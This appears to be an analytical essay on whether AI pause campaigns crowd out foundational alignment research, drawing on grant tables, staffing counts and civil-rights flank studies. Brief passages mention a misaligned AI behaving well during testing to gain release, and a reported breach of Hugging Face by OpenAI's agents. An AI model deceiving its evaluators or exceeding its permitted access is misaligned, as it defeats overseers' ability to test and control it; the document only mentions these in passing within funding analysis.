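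The dangers also differ. The epidemics that people feared in 1974 never came, though Fredrickson warned against using that hindsight to judge the decision to stop. Biologists learned that their experiments were safe by doing them cautiously and finding no harm, which limits what the case can teach about AI. A few years without an accident would be weaker evidence that an AI is safe, because a misaligned system, unlike bacteria, might behave well during testing in order to be released.

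Seismologists had to allow for an opponent who was trying to fool them. Latter's cavity was a way to cheat that the Geneva experts had not considered. Finding it made the detection system look worse but left negotiators better informed. Researchers who test AI models for hidden goals also have to work out how a system could deceive them before they trust a clean result.

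## What grant records show about shared donors

Unlike the test-ban campaigners and seismologists of the 1950s, many slowdown campaigners and alignment researchers apply to the same few rich donors, so they are more likely to compete for money. Grant records show how much those donors gave to each group. They also suggest that foundational research competes for this money more with applied safety work on current models than with slowdown advocacy.

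### The sums involved

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is by far the largest donor to AI safety. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Manifund, a site where donors fund projects in public, estimates in its *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) that Coefficient Giving gave about $409 million to AI safety in 2025. Manifund also collected figures for other funders, and describes many of them as best guesses.

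| Funder | 2025 ($ million) | 2026, expected ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 | 40 |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 |

Some money may be counted twice because these funders sometimes give through each other. Coefficient's figure for 2026 also covers all catastrophic risks. Even so, PauseAI has spent under $600,000 since 2023, or less than $200,000 a year, while these funders gave roughly $550 million in 2025.

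Alignment researchers can also get money that campaigners can't. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) leads the Alignment Project, a research fund that also takes contributions from AI companies and philanthropists. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* announced the project's first grants and put the total fund at £27 million. A government-led research fund is unlikely to pay for protests, so campaigns take little or no money from it.

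In their 2026 appeal for PauseAI, da Rui and Fournes asked for $300,000 a year to keep the executive team and two annual conferences going, and for more to expand. About $1 million would pay for more organisers, a policy director and a fundraiser, and about $3.5 million would also pay for advertising and staff to lobby in several countries. That $3.5 million is less than 1 percent of what Coefficient gave in 2025 but nearly as much as the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave to foundational research that year, so the possible damage to that research depends on which donor pays.

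PauseAI expected to run out of money in October 2026, and it is unclear whether it has found more. In late November, Vael Gates, who founded a grassroots group, still described such groups as very underfunded compared with the rest of AI safety (*AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, 2026). Gates thinks grassroots advocacy may be the most underfunded part of the field, given how urgent it is.

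### How one fund divided its money

The Survival and Flourishing Fund, or SFF, distributes money mainly for Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Its records are especially useful because a single grant round covers both campaigning and research. Evaluators called recommenders estimate how much good each extra dollar would do at each organisation. Tallinn decides how much weight to give each recommender, and software combines their estimates into a set of grants. The fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists 88 grants worth $34.33 million in total.

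Nearly all the grants are for general support, so we can only sort them by what each organisation mainly does. In the table below, slowdown advocacy covers organisations that publicly ask for a pause, a slowdown or a ban. Foundational research covers theory and general methods, including programmes that train people to do this work. Applied research covers groups that mainly test or study current models. Groups that lobby or campaign for other AI rules have their own row.

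| Main work of the organisation | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Slowdown advocacy | $1.6 million | 5% |
| Other AI lobbying and campaigning | $3.8 million | 11% |
| Foundational alignment research | $3.8 million | 11% |
| Applied safety research | $3.0 million | 9% |
| Everything else | $22.2 million | 65% |

MIRI is the only organisation in the first row. PauseAI, PauseAI US and ControlAI are not on the list. The second row consists of the AI Policy Institute, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode, the Center for Humane Technology and the Secure AI Project. Counting all five as slowdown advocates would give a total of $5.4 million. Adding the AI Futures Project, which published Plan A the following year, would bring it to $7.4 million.

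The largest foundational grants went to PIBBSS, which supports research on the principles of intelligent behaviour ($1,014,000), ACS Research ($706,000) and the Eisenstat Research Program ($593,000). The row also includes grants to Timaeus, Live Theory, the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory, the Agent Foundations Field Network (two grants), and the theorists John Wentworth, David Lorell and James Payor. The applied groups are Palisade Research, FAR AI, METR, the Center for AI Safety and a laboratory at the University of Toronto.

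Some of these classifications are debatable. PIBBSS researchers work on a wide range of subjects, and excluding the group would reduce the total for foundational research to $2.8 million, slightly below applied research. Palisade demonstrates dangerous behaviour in AI models partly to inform policymakers, so it could also count as a campaigning group. But under any reasonable classification, most of the money went to work other than slowdown advocacy or foundational research. Biosecurity groups alone received $2.3 million, more than MIRI.

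MIRI also handles money for research. Half of the Eisenstat grant, which was for theoretical work, was due to go through MIRI. Classifying grants by organisation can miss arrangements like this.

### What the next dollar would have bought

The Survival and Flourishing Fund also published simulations of what its process would have funded with either $5 million or $15 million more (*Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round*, 2025). Some entries name only the charity that handles the money, so the amounts for foundational research are uncertain.

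| | With $5 million more | With $15 million more |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI | $30,000 | $160,000 |
| Foundational groups | $110,000–190,000 | $490,000–1,080,000 |
| Applied groups | $630,000 | $2,690,000 |

These figures allow a rough estimate of how much more money foundational groups would have received without MIRI's grant. If Tallinn had given MIRI nothing and divided the $1.6 million among the next most promising grants as in the $5 million simulation, foundational groups would have received at most about 4 percent of it, or roughly $60,000. The five applied groups would have received about $210,000. Most of the rest would have gone to other work, such as biosecurity and policy research.

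In this case, slowdown advocacy seems to have crowded out very little foundational research. But removing a grant is not quite the same as enlarging the budget, and the estimate covers only one donor in one year. Tallinn offered $1,392,000 of the money for MIRI as a matching pledge, payable only if other people gave MIRI the same amount by the end of 2025. Some of those people might otherwise have given to research.

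Foundational groups got slightly more than applied groups in the actual round, but in the simulations applied groups would have got at least twice as much as foundational groups from an extra $15 million. METR, which tests what AI models can do, would have received $1.2 million alone. The recommenders thought the most valuable foundational projects already had nearly enough money, while applied groups could still use more of it well. A shortage of good foundational projects, rather than competition for money, may therefore have limited SFF's spending on them.

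SFF's budget isn't fixed, either. The fund gave more than the $10–20 million it had planned for 2025, and according to its *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*, each of its main rounds in 2023 and 2024 also exceeded its estimate. If good applications persuade Tallinn to give more, a new campaign might receive a grant without reducing any researcher's funding.

### How donors respond to each other

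One of SFF's 2026 recommenders wrote *SFF is very suboptimal*, a critical account of the process. It mentions that Good Ventures, Tuna and Moskovitz's foundation, already fully funds some safety organisations. Good Ventures is often happy for more flexible donors to skip those organisations and support good projects that it doesn't fund.

Suppose a testing group needs $2 million, and Good Ventures will pay whatever other donors don't. If another donor moves $1 million from the group to a campaign, Good Ventures makes up the difference. The testing group loses nothing, but Good Ventures has $1 million less for everything else. A theorist who depends on that donor has nobody to make up the loss. Foundational research is therefore more likely to lose money to campaigns if large foundations are less willing to fund it.

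The Future of Life Institute both campaigns and gives grants, so the two can compete for its budget. It gave $7.08 million in 2025, including $2.3 million to the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment. In autumn 2026, Manifund reported that the institute had stopped taking applications for its PhD fellowships while it reassessed them. The only grant programme still open paid people to make online content about AI safety. This is consistent with campaigning crowding out research funding, though the institute may have paused the fellowships for unrelated reasons.

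### Applied work as a rival

Coefficient says it committed $351 million in 2025 to technical safety, security and building up the field. That total includes both foundational and applied work, but one very large grant, of more than $70 million over two years, went to Redwood Research, an applied group that develops ways to keep potentially misaligned AIs under control. Redwood is receiving about nine times as much per year as SFF gave to all foundational research in 2025. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reported that Redwood investigated the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents.

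Other funders have put money into testing. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* describes a fund of more than $10 million for safety research and independent evaluations of AI models. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropists, including Tallinn, contributed to it. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on their giving, made five grants in the first half of 2026, some of them to help regulators test models. It argued that regulators had the legal authority to test frontier models but often lacked the means.

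The funds that specialise in foundational work look very small beside these. The Corrigibility Research Fund supports the kind of research that MIRI once did on shutdown buttons. It gave $132,000 to eight of more than 100 applicants in its first round and has since paid $75,000 in prizes for existing work. The total is about what PauseAI spends in a year. ILIAD, another specialist funder, invites proposals for foundational alignment research but does not publish the size of its grants.

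Foundational work does get some larger grants. Coefficient is giving $10 million to an institute that the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman is setting up, and some of the Alignment Project's 60 grants may be for theory. A full comparison would require classifying all of Coefficient's grants, but its public database leaves out some of the largest, including the grant to Redwood and $160 million for an organisation called Resolution.

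Donors have understandable reasons to prefer applied work. A regulator can use a new test within months, while a donor may need expert help to tell whether a theory is promising. Lightcone Commons, a new platform where donors share evaluators, says there are few reliable signs of a good grant and that many projects take specialist knowledge to judge.

Applied research is more likely than slowdown advocacy to compete with foundational research for money, because it receives far more funding and appeals to many of the same donors. But not all of that money could have gone to foundational research. AI companies may pay for tests because they need the results, and Founders Pledge wanted to help regulators do their jobs. If these funders couldn't pay for testing, they might not fund alignment research at all.

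### SFF's dispute over advocacy

In 2026 Moskovitz joined Tallinn as a second donor to the main round of the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The fund had expected to recommend $14–28 million across the round's three panels of recommenders, which it calls tracks. It recommended $63.13 million in 115 grants, of which Tallinn is paying $34.10 million and Moskovitz $29.03 million. The Freedom Track recommended $31.22 million of the total, compared with an expected $2–4 million.

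We can't tell from the size of the Freedom Track whether campaigns or research gained more. SFF created it to fund work against concentrations of power, but its recommenders can support any kind of project. In 2025 they were responsible for about 97 percent of MIRI's grant and 99 percent of PIBBSS's, so the same few people decided that both slowdown advocacy and foundational research deserved money.

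*SFF is very suboptimal* criticized the new eligibility rules in the 2026 round as confusing. Some of the rules were meant to avoid funding a large fraction of "advocacy" projects. The author thought the rules wasted recommenders' time, left applicants uncertain and might cause SFF to miss good grants.

Survival and Flourishing Corp (SFC) runs the process. In September its chief executive, Ethan Ashkie, acknowledged that the process had caused confusion, delays and a backlash from some evaluators. He also said SFC had not gone ahead with some applications that evaluators wanted to fund. According to Manifund, SFC says it does not want to work with people who spread messages advocating violence, or to recommend work that would foreseeably inflame and coarsen public debate about AI.

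SFC had asked a panel of nine outside organisations to give a positive or negative opinion on 30 to 35 disputed grants, or to abstain. SFC later said that the panel could not approve or veto grants and that SFC's earlier messages had wrongly suggested it could. SFC has named four members: the Center for AI Safety, FAR AI, the Foundation for American Innovation and CHAI, a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley. The first three were on SFF's 2025 grant list, so SFC was partly relying on past grantees to assess other applicants.

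Neither account of the dispute identifies the unsuccessful applications, so it is unclear whether any came from slowdown groups. PauseAI US had complained about an earlier round in its Manifund listing, which by April 2025 included the line "SFF main round did us dirty!" This suggests that PauseAI US was disappointed with the result, but it isn't evidence that SFF had a policy against campaigns for a pause.

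Tallinn's published priorities include speed limits for AI, off-switches and committees that can veto projects. SFC says it objects to violent or inflammatory messages, which suggests that a campaign's tone matters more to the fund than its aim of slowing AI. In October SFF withdrew a recommended grant to Wentworth, one of the theorists it had supported in 2025, because it found some of his public statements objectionable.

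Other large donors have said less about campaigns, but their rules and interests sometimes make them unlikely to fund one. Schmidt Sciences concentrates on academic research. Macroscopic's AI programme covers misuse, the welfare of AI systems and cooperation between them. The Long-Term Future Fund closed in August, and its managers said that one reason was institutional friction over grants for work close to policy. None of this shows that these donors oppose a pause.

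US tax law also limits which campaigns can compete with research groups for some donations. Ordinary charities (501(c)(3) organisations) may do only a limited amount of lobbying. A 501(c)(4) organisation can lobby much more, but gifts to it aren't tax-deductible. Money already in a donor's charitable account generally can't fund a 501(c)(4)'s lobbying, so 501(c)(4) campaigns generally don't compete for it. PauseAI US is a 501(c)(3), so it can compete with research groups for this money.

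### PauseAI's account of crowding out

PauseAI includes crowding out in a published list of ways it could fail. Da Rui and Fournes admit that crowding out is hard to observe directly.

PauseAI would watch for indirect signs of harm by checking whether its funding comes from the same donors as other valuable work and whether its results per dollar hold up as it grows. It would also listen if people it trusts said that a better project needed funding more. To reduce the risk, it plans to look for donors who would not otherwise support AI safety, vary its funding sources and consult outside advisers. If it found that it was doing harm, it could shrink, hand work to other groups or merge with them.

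These are sensible precautions, but they depend mostly on PauseAI's own judgement. A campaign that believes it is decisive for human survival will seldom conclude that someone else needs the money more. Da Rui and Fournes also call the damage reversible because donors can redirect future funding. That is true of next year's grants, but a researcher who has left the field for lack of money may not come back.

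The plan to find new donors is easier to check. PauseAI France has more than a hundred paying members and employs its own staff. Its small membership fees probably take very little money from research. But da Rui and Fournes presumably hoped that existing AI safety donors would fund the appeal for $300,000 to $3.5 million.

If PauseAI published the share of its income that came from people who already gave to AI safety, donors could judge much better the risk that it diverts money from existing safety work. A campaign that raised $1 million could divert at most $100,000 if 90 percent of the money came from new donors, but up to $900,000 if only 10 percent did.

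### Money from AI companies and their staff

Donors may soon have much more money to give. Anthropic went public in autumn 2026. It has pledged 5 percent of its shares to charity, and its seven co-founders say they will give away 80 percent of their stakes, according to KQED's *Anthropic's Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. Before the sale, Stan reported that as much as $40 billion a year in new giving depended on the stock market listings of two AI companies. Much of this may go to causes unrelated to AI, but 1 percent of $40 billion would roughly match Coefficient's AI safety giving in 2025.

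With that much money, research and campaigns might no longer have to compete for the same few grants. But the new donors may strongly prefer research. People who made their fortunes at a frontier lab have personal and financial reasons to favour making AI safe over halting it, and they are likely to understand technical research better than political organising. One donor who commented on da Rui and Fournes's appeal was looking for causes that would not soon be "inundated with Anthropic money". PauseAI US seemed a good choice because its founder condemns people who work for Anthropic.

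The preference may be weaker than critics fear, since Amodei and more than a thousand AI company employees have called for a possible slowdown. No published figures show how staff divide their donations between research and campaigns. If most of the new money does go to research, donors without ties to the labs could leave research funding to lab employees and support campaigns instead, so campaigns might benefit indirectly.

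Some funders are trying to limit their financial ties to AI companies. Astralis, which hopes to raise about $100 million in 2026, refuses money from major AI companies and their employees. Coefficient sometimes invests in AI companies, but by default it gives the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation. It says this keeps its policy grants independent of any financial interest in the companies that new rules would affect. The OpenAI Foundation, however, owns a large stake in OpenAI. It plans to spend heavily on AI safety and related work but has not yet published a list of those grants.

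Dependence on AI wealth also creates a problem that the simple model left out. If a campaign won a long halt, AI companies' share prices might collapse, and much of the money for alignment research would disappear just as researchers gained the time to use it. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (2026), Manifund's founder, Austin Chen, asks how well safety funding would survive an 80 percent fall in the labs' value, and suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz are heavily exposed to AI too.

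One person who replied to Chen thought this might not matter, because money would be worth much less in such a world. That could be true if share prices fell because AI had stopped improving, but it would not be true of a halt meant to give alignment researchers more time. Donors who support a pause could guard against the problem by selling some of their shares now and setting the money aside for research.

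### Where the money would otherwise have gone

Grant lists can't show where the money would have gone otherwise. If a slowdown group is missing from a list, the donor may have rejected it, or the group may have applied too late or not at all. If a group is listed, other donors may have given it less in response.

Donors have a reason to hide their intentions. Lightcone Commons points out that each donor to a nonprofit would like the others to pay first, because that leaves more money for projects that only that donor cares about. A foundation might be willing to fund a theorist but wait to see whether Tallinn does. If he does, the record will show a grant from Tallinn and nothing from the foundation, although the foundation would have funded the theorist if he hadn't.

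The Survival and Flourishing Fund's process could provide better evidence than an ordinary grant list, because it records how much each recommender valued the alternatives. The fund allows recommenders to publish their estimates if they protect the anonymity of colleagues and the privacy of applicants. If enough recommenders did this, and Tallinn and Moskovitz published the weights they gave each one, anyone could recalculate the 2026 round without the slowdown groups and see who would have received the money those groups got.

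## What careers, staffing and surveys show about shared talent

Campaigns could take people away from foundational research even if donors had plenty of money for both. MIRI is the clearest case because it moved from research to campaigning and published its spending throughout.

### MIRI before and after the change

MIRI now spends about as much as it did at the height of its research programme, but on very different work.

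| Year | Spending | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $7.7 million | Alignment research, with the team at its largest |
| 2022 | $5.4 million | A review of strategy and some smaller research programmes |
| 2024 | About $5.6 million | Hiring for communications and governance |
| 2025 | About $7.1 million | A book on superintelligence, talks with policymakers and a draft treaty |
| 2026 (planned) | About $8 million | More communications and governance, with new staff |

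MIRI's alignment research began shrinking about two years before its campaigning grew, so these totals probably don't mean that campaigning pushed research out. MIRI (2024) wrote in its end-of-year update that it began cutting back alignment research in late 2020 and 2021 and turned to public awareness and governance in 2023. It wasn't short of money either, since it expected to finish 2024 with $16 million in reserve, enough for two years.

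Campaigning had a more direct effect in 2024. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) said the institute was still supporting several technical research programmes. That June, MIRI parted with its Agent Foundations team. Its leaders had considered giving the team a new focus, or letting it run independently with its own restricted funding while remaining legally part of MIRI, but decided against both.

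Abram Demski, a member of the team, described how this affected him in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024). Discussions about the team's future, followed by grant and job applications, had taken up much of his research time that year. More than a month after losing his job, he had no new grant and was asking readers for monthly donations. He still planned to continue the same research, but more openly, because he thought MIRI's secrecy had slowed it down.

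Demski and two other former MIRI researchers, Scott Garrabrant and Sam Eisenstat, have since joined the new Agent Foundations team at Resolution, a nonprofit. Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute and Timaeus, a small theory group, founded it in June 2026 under the name Sequent (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 461*). Gillen writes in *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team* that the team will carry on in the spirit of the old MIRI group. These researchers lost time and security when MIRI changed direction, but they didn't become campaigners.

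Two of MIRI's leaders, Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, have become campaigners. They set up the Agent Foundations team and are now part of a communications staff of about seven. Daniel Filan, who hosts a podcast about alignment research, joined MIRI's governance team as a technical writer in 2024.

MIRI's 2026 budget sets aside $3.2 million for outreach, $2.6 million for operations and $2.3 million for research, most of it on governance. The budget may grow further, since MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports gifts of $10 million from Dustin Moskovitz and $2.9 million from an anonymous donor, which will let MIRI hire with more confidence. Previous donors supplied 62 percent of the individual donations in the 2025 fundraiser. MIRI had last held a fundraiser in 2019, when it was mainly a research group, so some of these donors had probably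 paid for alignment research.

### Researchers who changed course

Most of the well-known people who have moved into campaigning or policy had not been doing foundational research. Daniel Kokotajlo worked on forecasting and governance at OpenAI before he founded the AI Futures Project. David Krueger ran a group at Cambridge that studied the safety of machine learning systems, and later founded Evitable, a nonprofit that organises the public against the race to superintelligence. Connor Leahy co-founded Conjecture, an alignment company, in 2022, and in April 2026 he was coaching PauseAI US's volunteers before their meetings in Congress.

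Theoretical research probably lost more when Paul Christiano became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute in 2024. He had founded the Alignment Research Center, one of the few groups that work mainly on theory. But the Safety Institute is a government body that tests AI models, so his move is evidence of competition from government rather than from campaigns.

Some people have moved towards research. Geoffrey Irving left his post as chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute to lead Resolution. Daniel Murfet, another founder, had earlier given up a tenured post in pure mathematics to work on alignment theory. Resolution's founders attribute their decision to the state of alignment research and don't credit any campaign. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited computer scientists, has a clearer link to campaigning. He signed the 2023 open letter calling for a pause and in 2025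 founded LawZero, a nonprofit that does safety research. But he has said that ChatGPT changed his mind about the danger, so he might have made the same move without the letter.

Gillen's choice shows why people's opinions are a poor guide to their careers. He generally ranks work to delay superintelligence above technical safety work, and thinks most safety research will be of little use if superintelligence comes soon. He still works on theory because he sees value in slowly building up the knowledge that alignment needs.

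A list of famous names also leaves out people at the start of their careers. A mathematics student who joins a campaign instead of applying for a research fellowship won't appear on any research group's staff list. A student who hears about AI risk at a protest and takes up alignment ten years later won't appear on one until then. Nobody has counted either kind of student, and a few dozen could matter in a field this small.

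### Who joins PauseAI

About 200 people apply to volunteer with PauseAI every month, according to da Rui and Fournes. They say most early volunteers were new to organising and advocacy. PauseAI US has described a coalition that includes artists worried about copyright and members of the actors' union.

Many of these people would never have worked on alignment theory. A founding director of PauseAI Australia, who teaches maths, replied to da Rui and Fournes that writing to politicians was probably the most useful thing a person with no technical skills or money could do. The director estimated that about half of the people who join care much less about extinction than about other harms from AI. If this one organiser's guess is roughly right, these recruits are even less likely to have considered alignment research. Another volunteer, who works in IT automation, commented on *Existential AI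 safety needs an effective social movement* that they felt unsuited to advocacy but did it because so few others would.

PauseAI's leaders are more likely to have had a choice between campaigning and technical work. Maxime Fournes, its chief executive, had worked in deep learning for about ten years when he became worried about superintelligence. He spent six months deciding where he could do the most good, then worked full-time for PauseAI for two years without pay. Someone with his background could probably have found a job in technical safety, though not necessarily in theoretical research.

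PauseAI also looks for organisers where research groups recruit. In Germany, it finds some of its local group leaders through outreach to AI safety communities and to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. Da Rui and Fournes cite studies showing that people usually join movements through someone they already know. A campaign that starts among people worried about AI safety will therefore tend to recruit from those circles at first, and less so as it grows.

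### How many people do each kind of work

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) is the most detailed recent headcount. It lists organisations and estimates each one's staff in full-time equivalents, so two half-time people count as one. The table adds up the relevant entries.

| Group | Full-time equivalents |
|---|---|
| All technical AI safety | About 600 |
| Agent foundations only | 8 |
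| Foundational groups, counted more broadly | 33 |
| All non-technical AI safety | About 500 |
| Groups labelled "advocacy" | 79 |
| Groups that campaign for a pause, slowdown or ban | 45 |

The broader count of foundational groups adds the Alignment Research Center, Timaeus, Simplex, PIBBSS, ACS and a British government programme on provably safe AI. It still leaves out theorists at universities and labs whom the author counted under other headings. The 45 campaigners work at PauseAI, the Future of Life Institute, ControlAI and MIRI.

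The numbers in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* are rough. Its author looked at team pages, LinkedIn and published work and then made "an intuitive guess". One reader thought Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people, not 30. A reader who works at one of the listed centres commented that perhaps a quarter of the centre's 25 staff did relevant work.

PauseAI's figure of 20 is especially hard to interpret, because an organisation that spends less than $200,000 a year can't pay 20 full-time staff. The figure must include volunteers or employees of PauseAI US. Volunteers could easily account for it. If 2,400 people apply in a year and one in ten stays, giving three hours a week, their combined hours equal those of 18 full-time employees.

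The author estimated that technical safety staff had increased by about 21 percent a year since 2010 and non-technical staff by about 30 percent. Both rates are probably too low, because the author assumed that every organisation had been its current size since it was founded. Campaigns haven't stopped technical safety from growing, but the headcount can't show whether it would have grown faster without them.

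Losing a few people would matter far more to foundational work than to technical safety as a whole. Agent foundations would lose more than a third of its people if three of its researchers became campaigners, while the loss of three people who test language models would be hard to notice.

### What researchers say about slowing down

The largest survey of AI researchers to cover the pace of progress is from autumn 2023. The research group AI Impacts wrote to people who had recently published at leading AI conferences and received 2,778 replies, a response rate of about 15 percent. In one question, it asked what speed of global AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, assuming any change in speed affected all projects equally. About 35 percent chose a slower speed, 27 percent the current speed and 38 percent a faster one.

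The condition in that question removes the worry that a rival would race ahead, so someone who preferred slower AI progress worldwide could still oppose a national slowdown. Few of the respondents were alignment researchers, and AI has changed greatly since 2023.

Evidence about alignment researchers in particular is thinner. Haiku, a PauseAI volunteer who co-founded a website about alignment plans, interpreted one survey of them as showing that most doubted the field would solve alignment in time and that most supported a pause to let it catch up. Haiku gave no sample size, response rate or question wording, and a campaigner isn't a neutral reader, so this interpretation is weak evidence of researchers' views.

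A survey could measure competition for people by asking campaigners what they would be doing otherwise, asking researchers whether they had considered leaving to campaign, and checking a few years later what both groups had done. Better surveys of support for a pause wouldn't measure this, because a researcher can support a pause without ever working for one, as Gillen does.

### What limits foundational research

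Campaigns harm research most if they take the resource it lacks most. Five years ago that might have been money, at least for some people. In early 2021, AI Safety Support, a group that helped people enter the field, surveyed people interested in AI safety. *Analysis of AI Safety Surveys for Field-Building Insights* reports that academics worried less about funding than people in industry did, and were much more interested in reading lists and project ideas.

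Money is now a smaller obstacle for well-connected theorists. Coefficient Giving's $160 million grant to Resolution took six weeks from first conversation to confirmation. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $52 million of it depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing power the group needs. Coefficient Giving presumably made some of the money conditional on hiring because it thinks good people may be harder to find than funds. Less established theorists may still struggle for money, as Demski did in 2024.

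AI safety research has plenty of beginners. By one estimate, research fellowships in the field will produce 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026, more than three times the number of technical staff in the 2025 headcount. Many of the fellowships accept fewer than 3 percent of applicants. If a successful applicant leaves to join a campaign, someone nearly as good can usually replace them, so research loses little.

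Experienced researchers are much harder to replace. Resolution's founders say a shortage of them is one thing stopping donors from spending more, since new groups need them as founders. Beginners also need them as mentors. If a campaign recruits someone who supervises five junior researchers, all five may lose their supervisor.

By this measure, Resolution competes with other foundational groups for staff more than any campaign does. It wants 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years, more than all the foundational groups in the broad count have combined, though some will be engineers and operations staff. It pays well above the usual rate for nonprofits and universities. Its founders admit they may make the shortage worse by recruiting the same people as other groups, and they don't plan to train beginners who need a lot of mentoring. Applied groups are hiring too. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30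 Million in Multi-Funder Support* describes plans to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30.

A shortage of good ideas may be the hardest limit on research to remove. Resolution hopes that AI systems will do much of the routine work of proving theorems and running experiments, but its founders think that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, and that people learn this judgement through long experience and close mentoring. If AI takes over the routine work, losing someone with that judgement will set research back even more. Gillen's team joined Resolution partly to try using AI in this way, though he isn't sure how much it will help.

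### Where the skills overlap

Campaigns mostly need different abilities from alignment research. PauseAI asks its onboarding volunteers to spend two to five hours a week hosting welcome calls and helping new members settle in. PauseAI US wants local group leaders to know something about AI governance and to give five to ten hours a week. A good theorist may be bad at both jobs. One technical researcher who commented on da Rui and Fournes's essay wanted PauseAI in Britain to talk more about extinction, but preferred to stay in research rather than help because they did not much like dealing with the public.

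The two activities overlap more in technical governance, which includes finding ways to verify that a country isn't secretly training a banned model. MIRI's governance team does this work to support a halt, and FAR.AI is setting up a technical governance division. Employers in AI policy say they particularly need people who understand both the technology and government. Such people could often work in applied safety research instead, but fewer would be suited to agent foundations.

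Campaigns and research groups also compete for managers. PauseAI would hire an operations director if it raised $1 million a year, and Resolution is recruiting operations staff. Senior people who understand AI safety and can run a growing organisation are scarce across the field. A campaign that hired one might delay a research group's expansion, even if it hired no researchers.

### The time of senior researchers

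Campaigns also depend on well-known scientists who stay in their jobs. Da Rui and Fournes say that experts such as Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell help create the agreement among leaders that a pause would require. Russell gave the main speech at PauseAI's conference in the European Parliament in February 2026, and 152 professors signed a statement that its German chapter wrote. A signature takes minutes and a speech perhaps a few days, so campaigns can gain a lot from scientists without taking much time from research.

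Campaigns take more away from research when the same few people do most of the talking. MIRI said in 2025 that its chief executive, its president and its governance researchers had handled most of its meetings with policymakers and security officials. It wanted to hire more spokespeople and free more of its current spokespeople's time. The hours Soares and Yudkowsky spent on interviews probably took little away from alignment research, because they had already lost hope in it.

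Active theorists would give up more. If all 33 people in the broad count spent one working day a month on public argument, foundational research would lose the equivalent of about one and a half full-time people. The loss would be similar if one or two of them left to campaign full time, except that those who stayed could still mentor.

One reader of MIRI's June 2024 newsletter thought that separating advocacy from theoretical research could help both. MIRI could take more controversial positions without tying the theorists to them, and the theorists might find it easier to raise money. Resolution's founders still want room for public argument, and they chose not to join a frontier lab partly because "We might need to yell". If they find only obstacles to alignment, they want to be free to say so loudly, though they would then have to decide how much research time to give up to do that.

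## Experiments on how radical campaigners affect moderate ones

Campaigners can also change how other people see researchers, even without taking any of the researchers' money or staff. Sociologists have studied this mostly within protest movements, where they call it the radical flank effect. Jo Freeman wrote about a "radical flank" in the American women's movement in 1975, and Herbert Haines coined "radical flank effect" in 1984 while studying the civil rights movement. PauseAI US is counting on a positive effect, in which radicals help moderates.

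Haines explains in *Radical Flank Effects* that how radical a group is depends on how legitimate outside audiences find its aims, language and tactics. Many Americans once considered the NAACP radical, but by the 1960s it was one of the most moderate civil rights organisations.

### Money for the civil rights movement

In the 1960s many people thought that black militants were provoking a white backlash that hurt everyone working for civil rights. Haines tested this by collecting figures for 1952 to 1970 on the money that seven civil rights organisations received from outside sources such as individuals, churches, unions, foundations and the government. The organisations ranged from the National Urban League, the most moderate, to the Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee (SNCC), the most radical. If the militants were doing harm, the moderates' income should have fallen as the militants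 became prominent.

The moderates' outside income instead generally grew from 1957, and the movement's total grew dramatically during the 1960s, according to *An Imperfect Assessment of Movement Flank Actions*, the political scientist Mary Nell Morgan's 1990 review of Haines's 1988 book. After 1965 less money went to the two most radical groups, SNCC and the Congress of Racial Equality (CORE). Haines concluded that the radicals had helped the moderates raise money. He also pointed out that Congress passed the major civil rights laws of 1964 and 1965 during a racial crisis, and that these laws met old demands of the moderates.

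This evidence is weaker than its fame suggests. Haines had to estimate or leave out 46 percent of the income. Morgan also complained that Haines didn't explain how he chose the seven organisations. The seven exclude the Black Muslims and the Black Panthers, although Haines's argument relies on both. The timing also fits his argument poorly, because the moderates' income started to rise three years before SNCC existed and nine years before the Panthers did. The movement was winning sympathy for other reasons in those years, so some of the money would surely have come anyway.

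Some donors behaved as Haines described. JTA's *Militant Negro Groups Lose Jewish Support Charged with Anti Semitism*, a news report from the time, covers the reaction to a CORE member's remarks about Jews. Joseph Willen, a senior officer of a Jewish charity federation in New York, said he had "switched" his support to the National Urban League and another group. The Ford Foundation gave its largest civil rights grants of 1965 to 1970 to the Urban League and the NAACP. According to Greater Diversity's *Funding a Social Movement*, a Ford officer favoured "rational" and "constructive" programmes over "the man in the street".

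Willen moved money from one part of the movement to another without changing the total. If PauseAI's donors moved their money to alignment research, the field wouldn't gain much, because PauseAI's budget is small. To increase funding substantially, campaigns would have to bring researchers new donors, as Haines thought the militants had done for the moderates.

### Contrast, threat and contamination

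Radical campaigners can help moderate ones by making them seem reasonable in comparison. A demand for higher taxes on oil companies sounds mild if another group wants to close the companies down, so people who dislike the radical group may come to like the moderate one more.

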